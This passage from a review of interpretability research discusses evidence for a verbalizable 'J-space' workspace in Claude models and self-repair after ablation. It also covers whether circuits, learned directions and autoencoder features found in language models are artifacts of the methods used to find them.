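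The last property Gurnee and colleagues tested was broadcast. Feed-forward layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They did not amplify the output directions of single neurons this strongly. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately from one token position to another.

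Ablating these heads disrupts the transfer of information between positions. In one experiment, the researchers added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message, and the model then had to report any inserted thought. It named the word in 54% of trials with the heads intact and in 9% with them ablated. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate. On ordinary text, ablating the original heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so the damage was fairly specific.

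### Swapping an intermediate step

The directions that the lens selects also play a role in the model's unspoken reasoning. This is more informative than their effect on what the model reports, which is not very surprising because the lens selects them by their effect on the model's words. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

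Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector already contains a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any intermediate step.

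Gurnee and colleagues also constructed representations of concepts by averaging activations instead of using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They swapped these parts in two tasks. In the reporting task, the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the top five predictions. In the reasoning task, a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the top prediction.

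| What the researchers swapped | Success in reporting | Success in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance in the reporting task and 10–15% in the reasoning task, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the part outside the J-space works mainly by causing later layers to put the new concept back into the J-space.

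### What stays outside

Much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space while it read a question about the passage. Claude then answered that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted in the middle. Results were similar across eight passages. The lens found the name of the language about equally often in every task, so finding a concept in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it there for that task.

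Other information enters the J-space only when the model is asked about it. To break lines at a regular width, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. While it was just continuing a text, the lens showed almost no character counts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the counts appeared, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

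They then suppressed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance barely fell on classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. On translation, summaries and analogies, it fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, and accuracy on questions with a hidden step dropped almost to zero under the heaviest ablation. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working.

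Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that still work without the J-space "automatic" and those that don't "flexible". These labels are not very precise. Without the J-space, recalling facts was easy in multiple-choice tests but hard in open trivia questions, and the researchers say they can't predict which category a given task belongs to. They also suggest defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it.

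### Does the workspace connect modules?

In the theory, the processes around the workspace are modules. Gurnee and colleagues state that they have no evidence that this is true in Claude. Their experiments show that many computations use the same medium, but those computations could be overlapping circuits that share neurons and interfere with each other, rather than separate modules.

The France experiment does not show that retrieving a capital and retrieving a language are separate processes. Both depend on the same country direction, and they may also share most of the later processing. Only a double dissociation would show that they are separate. The domain-specific neurons that Han and colleagues found are candidates for specialised processes, but a neuron can respond more strongly to one domain without working in isolation.

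Anthropic published three invited commentaries as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not, but they are less sure that these form one unified system. The lens finds vectors with large effects on the output, so it might collect many that have little else in common, such as some useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing. The results for the heads that copy J-lens vectors are averages, so these heads might carry only fragments of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues also ask what "global" broadcast means in a system without clear modules to receive it.

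Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the discovery a landmark. They write that a distinction between encapsulated modules and a workspace appears during training, but the evidence for modules does not support a claim that strong. They also list differences from the brain. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, while the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's processing. Loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the human workspace, while a forward pass moves through the layers only once. Their commentary is not fully independent, because it grew out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which ran some new experiments in response.

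None of these sources claims to have shown that Claude has subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it and discuss only access to information. Dehaene and Naccache think that Claude approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but urge caution because it lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain. *J-Space*, an outside article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

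### A partial replication in Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He and two collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short prompts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed. Swapping J-lens vectors weakly affected what the model reported, and the layers formed two or three overlapping bands instead of one clear workspace. Tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

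On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If so, swapping the country might change the answer directly. For now, the evidence that intermediate results pass through the J-space comes mainly from Claude.

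The collaborators also made a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed phrases meaning "what does this mean". Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the collaborators pushed the activations away from these phrases, Qwen gave a straightforward reply about the benefits of eggs.

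Nanda's best guess is that the phrases mark a subroutine for resolving ambiguity, which would make them a rare visible sign of a sub-process starting. The evidence is preliminary because the example replies were chosen by hand and steering can succeed simply by disrupting the model. Ablating the phrases is a gentler test of whether Qwen needs them, and it had little effect.

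## What happens when a part is removed?

Ablation is the usual way to test whether a model depends on a component. The result is easiest to interpret if the rest of the model behaves as before, but later components read a different residual stream after the ablation, so their outputs can change too. When those changes compensate for some of what the ablation removed, researchers call it self-repair.

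### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case of self-repair was in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found backup name-mover heads that take over when the three main ones are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this increase was protecting the answer, the researchers ablated the main heads again but held the backups at their original outputs, and the lead fell by a further 0.57. Other three-head ablations that did similar damage did not activate the same backups, so the backups' response was not a general reaction to damage.

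In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the predicted token's logit by more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower that logit, lowered it by less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

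### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start from a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. This leaves out anything the head does by influencing later components. If ablation removes the direct effect and nothing else changes, the logit should fall by exactly that amount. Self-repair is the difference between the expected and the actual fall:

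$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect removed} - (\text{logit before} - \text{logit after}).$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution, and this amount is called self-repair. If the logit rises after the ablation, the rest of the model has added back more than the head contributed. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, self-repair is negative, which means that later components contributed less to the correct token without the head.

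Rushing and Nanda applied this measure to single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of prompts chosen for one task. Many heads in the later layers showed partial self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

The measure is not very informative for early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating these layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect, because they work mainly by supplying information to later layers. The measure is also limited for the last layers, because few later components are available to compensate for their removal.

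### Where the missing signal comes from

One source of self-repair is a head that normally works against the answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied such a head in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

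In the indirect-object task, the same head suppresses the correct name, because that name also repeats an earlier word. If an experimenter ablates the name-mover heads, the model predicts the name less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to this head and one other like it.

Single neurons can have the same effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, in over 40% of the cases they examined, a single neuron among the final layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.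 The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

Normalisation contributes too. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are these numbers before and after the ablation, and no other component changes,

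$$\text{logit after} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit before} - \text{direct effect removed}).$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it causes normalisation to scale up the remainder by 2%, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling restores 38% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head mattered most, normalisation restored about 30% of its direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

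The backup heads need another explanation, because they add support for the right name instead of removing opposition to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier component writes a signal that a name is needed, and that the main heads respond to this signal and then cancel it. Without the main heads, the signal would remain for the backup heads to respond to. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally read, the backup heads started copying names. But this change also removes everything the layers in between have written, so it doesn't show which signal the backup heads respond to.

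### Switching on or responding in proportion?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a backup does not wait for a failure and then switch on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer.

Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, the researchers changed it gradually. They used a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. Between these limits, a later component's contribution to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

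$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose a component has an "own" contribution of 0.5 and a slope $\gamma$ of −1. It contributes −0.5 on a normal run, 0.5 at the halfway point and 1.5 when the signal is fully reversed. An experimenter who saw only the first and last values might think the component had a special response to failure, although the same rule produced all three values. If a component responded only to failure, its contribution would stay constant until the signal became weak enough, and then rise.

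Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a straight line, and all seven slopes were negative.

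Gong and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. Before any ablation, the backup heads already gave the right name a little support, and they contributed more as more of the main heads were removed. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied one-word verdicts and chose components whose outputs were related to truth or falsity, so other kinds of self-repair may not be linear.

A similar pattern appears in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer should therefore remove some of the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. This pattern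 can't explain the backup heads found in GPT-2, because GPT-2 doesn't have it.

### How much do larger models restore?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six sizes of Pythia on the indirect-object task. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name, and adjusted the damage so that every model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then worked out where the repair came from. The amounts below are in logits, and a negative fall means the right name's lead increased.

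| Model | Direct contribution removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other components | Restored by normalisation | Fall in the right name's lead | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
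| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models recovered everything they lost, and the two largest recovered about a third of what they lost. Weaker suppression accounted for most of the recovery in the smallest model but none in the next two, where other attention heads accounted for nearly all of it.

Backup heads still matter in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 of them at their normal outputs, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.30 logits, although the net change across all the other heads had been only 0.07. That net change may have been small because some heads made the damage worse while others repaired it, but the researchers haven't tested this.

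Model size alone can't explain how much self-repair occurs, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of what was lost in its middle layers and Pythia-6.9B restored only 32%. The Chinchilla experiment ablated whole layers on factual prompts, while the Pythia experiment ablated selected heads on a task about names. Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not match the damage there, so we can't add that result to the comparison.

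Repair may also depend on what the ablated heads do. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models don't repair the loss of induction heads, but Gong and colleagues' results suggest that these heads have some backups. Gong and colleagues used their method to choose extra induction heads for incomplete circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The chosen heads helped more than random ones in all eight models, but more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

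The type of ablation also matters. Setting the output of one head in Pythia-160M to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Normalisation must have caused this, because no other component came after the head.

Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale shows another problem with zero ablation. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −3, well beyond a full reversal. If the two values are 1 and −1, zero is halfway between them. The same procedure can therefore remove a signal in one neuron and strongly reverse it in another.

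### A weaker test of necessity

Name-mover heads normally copy the answer, but ablating them in Gong and colleagues' experiment reduced the right name's lead by only 11%. Ablation measures how well the model performs without a component, which can be very different from how much the component contributes on an ordinary run.

The same problem could affect the domain-specific neurons that Han and colleagues found. Mean and zero ablation of those neurons did limited damage, which might mean that the neurons contribute little or that other components compensate for their loss. Holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation would help distinguish these possibilities.

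Backup heads are hard to find because removing one does little while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, with and without the main heads present, and look for heads whose removal matters more without them. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score they tested that used only the intact model.

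Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still be detectable. The risk of overlooking a component is greater for borderline components and for tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

### Did training build a safeguard?

A backup head is temporarily active in an unusual sense, because its role grows only after an experimenter removes part of the model. Nobody ablates heads during ordinary use, so a head that served only as a backup would seem to waste parameters.

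Dropout may have encouraged backup components in GPT-2, but self-repair doesn't require it. Dropout randomly switches off activations during training, which favors models that have backups. Wang and colleagues suggested it as the cause in GPT-2 small. However, in models trained without dropout, McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect, and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout, but they have no evidence for this yet.

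Redundancy is a better explanation for the backup heads. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. They are backups only in the indirect-object task, where other heads usually copy the name first.

Other self-repair looks like a side effect. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, so it would be useful even if nobody ablated a head. Normalisation rescales the residual stream whatever caused the change, but it can't explain all self-repair. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, perhaps because replacing one realistic activation with another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector.

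Redundancy and side effects can therefore explain the best-studied cases, even if no head developed specifically to act as a backup. To show that one did, researchers would need evidence from training, for example that the head becomes a backup only if training sometimes disrupts the heads it replaces.

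## Could the parts be products of the method?

An ablation can show that a model depends on a part, but a researcher must first decide where the part begins and ends. Many methods for drawing these boundaries return an answer whether or not the model contains a matching part. A search for the smallest circuit that can do a task will usually find one, and an autoencoder will produce a list of features from almost any set of activations.

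### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, asked whether the usual tests for an explanation rule out all but one. They trained a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit in it, which nobody can do for a language model.

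The researchers first ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. With a cutoff of 0.25 the neuron computes OR, and with a cutoff of 0.75 it computes AND. Both labels fit all the activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

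The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms use different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1, but "A without B" and "B without A" are both 0. To test a match, the researchers replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value on another input, did the same to the matching neurons, and checked whether the outputs agreed. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

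The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

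Some of these explanations probably differ very little. A circuit could count as perfect even if it contained a neuron it didn't need, so the same mechanism may appear many times. A network can also contain two complete routes to an answer, in which case both circuits are real. Removing each route from the intact network would show how much the network relies on it, although self-repair could hide some of the damage. Two different algorithms that both match perfectly are a more serious problem, because they are conflicting accounts of how the network computes its answer.

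It is unclear what this means for language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, which may rule out many alternative explanations, but they are also much larger. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

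One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. If researchers only want to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. This reply is less helpful for claims about modules, which imply that one way of dividing the model is better than the others.

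Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Another approach is to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for this and demonstrates it on toy and pretrained language models. Such a comparison could show that two models work alike even if researchers can't agree on how they work.

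### Circuits that change with the measurement

Even when a search returns a single circuit, another reasonable search may return a different one. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score of the indirect-object circuit changed greatly with the type of ablation. Whether Hanna and colleagues found a separate group of grammar tasks depended on how they measured similarity.

The circuit found also depends on the prompts. Hanna and colleagues found only modest overlap between circuits even for different versions of one year-comparison task. To judge the overlap between two tasks, researchers could search for the same task's circuit twice, using different samples of the same kind of prompt. If those two circuits overlapped by only 0.3, an overlap of 0.15 between two tasks would be weak evidence that the tasks use separate parts.

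Results can also vary when a method learns a direction in activation space, because training starts from random values. The most common such method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. *Whose Effect Is It?* repeated a published experiment that had used this method to find a direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B. The published score was 109.8%, where 100% is the effect of copying the model's whole state at that layer. Three new training runs gave an average of 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction might have a larger or smaller effect than the whole state. Across seven models, the average score ranged from 79% to 199%.

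Different measures can also give different boundaries. Wang and colleagues traced information about the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small to four S-inhibition heads, two of them in layer 8 (counting from 0). In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues looked for the same information with distributed alignment search. Using the combined output of all the heads in layer 8, they could change the model's answer as intended in about 48% of cases. Leaving out either of the two S-inhibition heads lowered this success rate the most, which agrees with the original circuit. But using only those two heads worked in less than 20% of cases, and no single head worked on its own.

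Wu and colleagues concluded that nearly all the heads in the layer help carry the information. This conclusion depends partly on their measure, which counts only cases in which the answer changes completely. A head that moved the answer halfway every time would score 0%. The two studies agree on which heads matter most but differ on where the part ends.

### An effect that appears only when patched

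Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Copying a whole activation doesn't have this problem.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers read only the second. The activation is $a = (1, 0)$ on prompt A and $b = (-1, 0)$ on prompt B. If an experimenter copies the whole activation from A into B, only the first coordinate changes, so the output stays the same.

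Now suppose the experimenter copies only the part that lies along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

$$b + \big((a-b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt, and later layers respond to it. The experimenter might conclude that the diagonal carries the difference between A and B, although the model never used it for that. Patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, would set the second coordinate to −1. When the experimenter copies the whole activation, these two changes to the second coordinate cancel.

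Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained two directions to make the model behave as if the first two names had appeared in the opposite order. One was in the neurons of a feed-forward layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name-mover heads, and the other was in the residual stream at the same depth. According to Wang and colleagues, that feed-forward layer contributes little to the task.

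| What the researchers patched | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction trained in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that the layer's output matrix can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction trained in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole feed-forward activation slightly increased the right name's lead, but copying one direction within it nearly halved that lead. Most of the reduction disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. That part had no effect by itself, like the first coordinate in the example.

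The researchers expect the problem to be common. In any feed-forward layer between two parts that communicate through the residual stream, some combination of neurons can write the signal that the later part reads, because the output matrix can write in every direction. Another combination usually distinguishes the two prompts without affecting the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, for example, at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. Training a direction can then merge these two combinations into one. This training found such directions even after the researchers had replaced the layer's weights with random ones, so the directions can't be evidence of something that the layer learned.

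The same mechanism may explain why researchers can sometimes change what a model says about a subject by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. A successful edit can therefore create a new route to the answer, so it doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

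### Is it an illusion, and how often does it matter?

Wu and colleagues agree that directions like these are common, but they don't think "illusion" is the right word. They see the directions as part of how the network represents information, and think methods should be able to find them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject a direction the network really uses. Their example is a tiny network from the original paper that copies a number $x$ to its output. It turns $x$ into three values, $(x, 0, x)$, and then adds twice the second to the third. The third value carries the signal. If $x = 1$ and an experimenter replaces the third value with 5, the output becomes 5. But when Wu and colleagues patched only the part of this direction that affects the output, they got 1.8. Because most of the effect disappears, the test would classify the direction as an illusion.

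This calculation uses a vector of length less than 1, because part of the original has been removed. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and with that correction the output is 5. However, Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction also passes the corrected test, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and that direction is what remains in both cases. The example therefore shows that the test can fail to distinguish a real direction from an illusory one, but not for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

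Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right. They consider this a failure to find anything. They point out that the right name's lead can fall sharply when the probabilities have barely changed. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and the patch lowers this to 50.25%, with the rest going to the other name, the lead has fallen by half. Makelov and colleagues respond in their paper that several components often contribute to one answer, so three patches that each halved the lead would together reliably change the answer, even if none could do so alone.

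In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to produce one answer and probably wouldn't work on other facts.

A much broader study, *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often a learned direction has a larger effect than the state that contains it. It covered 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, using 78 tasks and six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these locations, typically by 14% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt. At 4,300 locations, the direction changed the answer even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4%, but about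 one in ten exceeded 43%.

In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 from a negative review moved the answer about a tenth of the way towards the negative one. The learned direction moved it 86% of the way. The effect fell to 9% when the researchers held the model's attention patterns fixed, because the direction had worked mainly by making the end of the prompt attend more to "cherished".

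To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, as with the two diagonals in the example above. Training that rewards larger effects tends to find such parts. When the researchers instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. The difference between average activations, which needs no training, also came close to the whole state's effect on most tasks.

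These results show that a larger effect isn't better evidence that the model uses a direction, and that experiments with learned directions need to also report the effect of the whole state. They don't settle whether a particular direction is an illusion, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream.

### Features in untrained networks

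Another way to test a method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with weights randomised in one of several ways.

In many settings, two standard kinds of score were similar for the trained models and the random ones, which produce nonsense. Reconstruction scores measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduces a model's activations. Automatic interpretability scores measure how well a description of a feature, usually written by another language model, predicts when the feature is active.

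A transformer with random weights still gives every token its own vector, so a feature that responds only to the word "dog" can exist before any training. Such a feature is easy to describe but is not evidence of what the model has learned. A feature that responds to dogs under many different names, or to a legal argument in several languages, would be much harder to get from random weights. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing the results with those from random networks.

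Their results don't show that the features from trained models are meaningless, because a feature can have a clear description in both networks but affect useful computation in only one. Testing this requires interventions, which also need controls. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate information in language models, for the observation that distributed alignment search finds causal effects even in a newly initialised model.

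CausalGym includes a control in which the method must learn arbitrary labels. A method's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control. On the typical task, distributed alignment search scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state, but it was more selective in only the two smallest of nine models. Much of its apparent advantage came from its ability to produce whatever answer it was trained to produce.

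Han and colleagues used GPT-2, a weak but trained model, to check whether the prompts alone would produce their division between kinds of reasoning. With a model that had random weights, they could not have separated the effects of word meaning from those of reasoning, because the model would have learned neither.

### Which checks help?

Testing on held-out inputs would expose a direction that has memorised its training examples, such as one that works for only a single pair of facts. But it doesn't catch every error, because a direction can work through the same unused route on new prompts. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that directions for the indirect-object task still had a larger effect than the whole prompt on new sentence templates in all 13 models tested. Larger changes to the type of sentence often removed the excess.

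A prediction made before the experiment is more convincing if rival explanations predict a different result. The swap of Texas for California in the Dallas prompt tested a prediction of this kind, and Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists was another. By contrast, a prediction that removing an important part will lower performance does little to distinguish one circuit from another.

Agreement between methods is most useful as evidence when the methods rely on different assumptions. Makelov and colleagues found a second direction for name position by working out which change in the residual stream would most shift the name-mover heads' attention. They did not train it on the model's answers, yet it was very similar to the direction they had trained, and patching it lowered the right name's lead by 111.5%. Agreement between two directions trained to maximise the same effect would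 be much weaker evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues test their weight decomposition by searching for removals that break it.

Benchmarks are supposed to make such comparisons routine. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark mostly scores methods for locating variables by how often an intervention produces the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. Some of its prompts, taken from an earlier benchmark called RAVEL, also require other facts about the same subject to stay unchanged. These prompts are particularly relevant to modularity because they test whether a part can change without affecting the rest. Copying the whole state fails completely on them because it changes every fact at once.

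A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2025 extended the benchmark and reported significant gains over distributed alignment search. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that at about half of the locations where a learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state, it also had higher accuracy. A method can therefore rank higher by exploiting a route that the model doesn't use.

Benchmarks can also contain ordinary mistakes. CausalGym's released code swapped two sets of token positions, which affected 19 of its 29 tasks. *Whose Effect Is It?* corrected this, and several simple methods then scored nearly as high as copying the whole state. Distributed alignment search still came first on all 19 tasks, but its lead over copying the whole state was the same kind of excess.

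Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing a method on models built to run a known algorithm, because they can check the results against that algorithm. These models are usually much simpler than language models, so a method that works on them may still fail on language models. For language models, the most useful check depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim | Check it most needs |
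|---|---|
| These components form the circuit for a task | Repeat the search with new prompts, random seeds and types of ablation, and look for other circuits that work equally well |
| Two tasks use separate parts | Compare their overlap with the overlap between two searches for the same task, then ablate each part and test both tasks |
| A direction carries a particular piece of information | Copy the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects |
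| Learned features are the model's own units | Apply the same method to a network with random weights, then test whether the features affect the output |
| The model uses a particular algorithm | Choose an intervention for which rival algorithms predict different answers |
| A part matters only on certain inputs | Ablate it on new inputs of both kinds |
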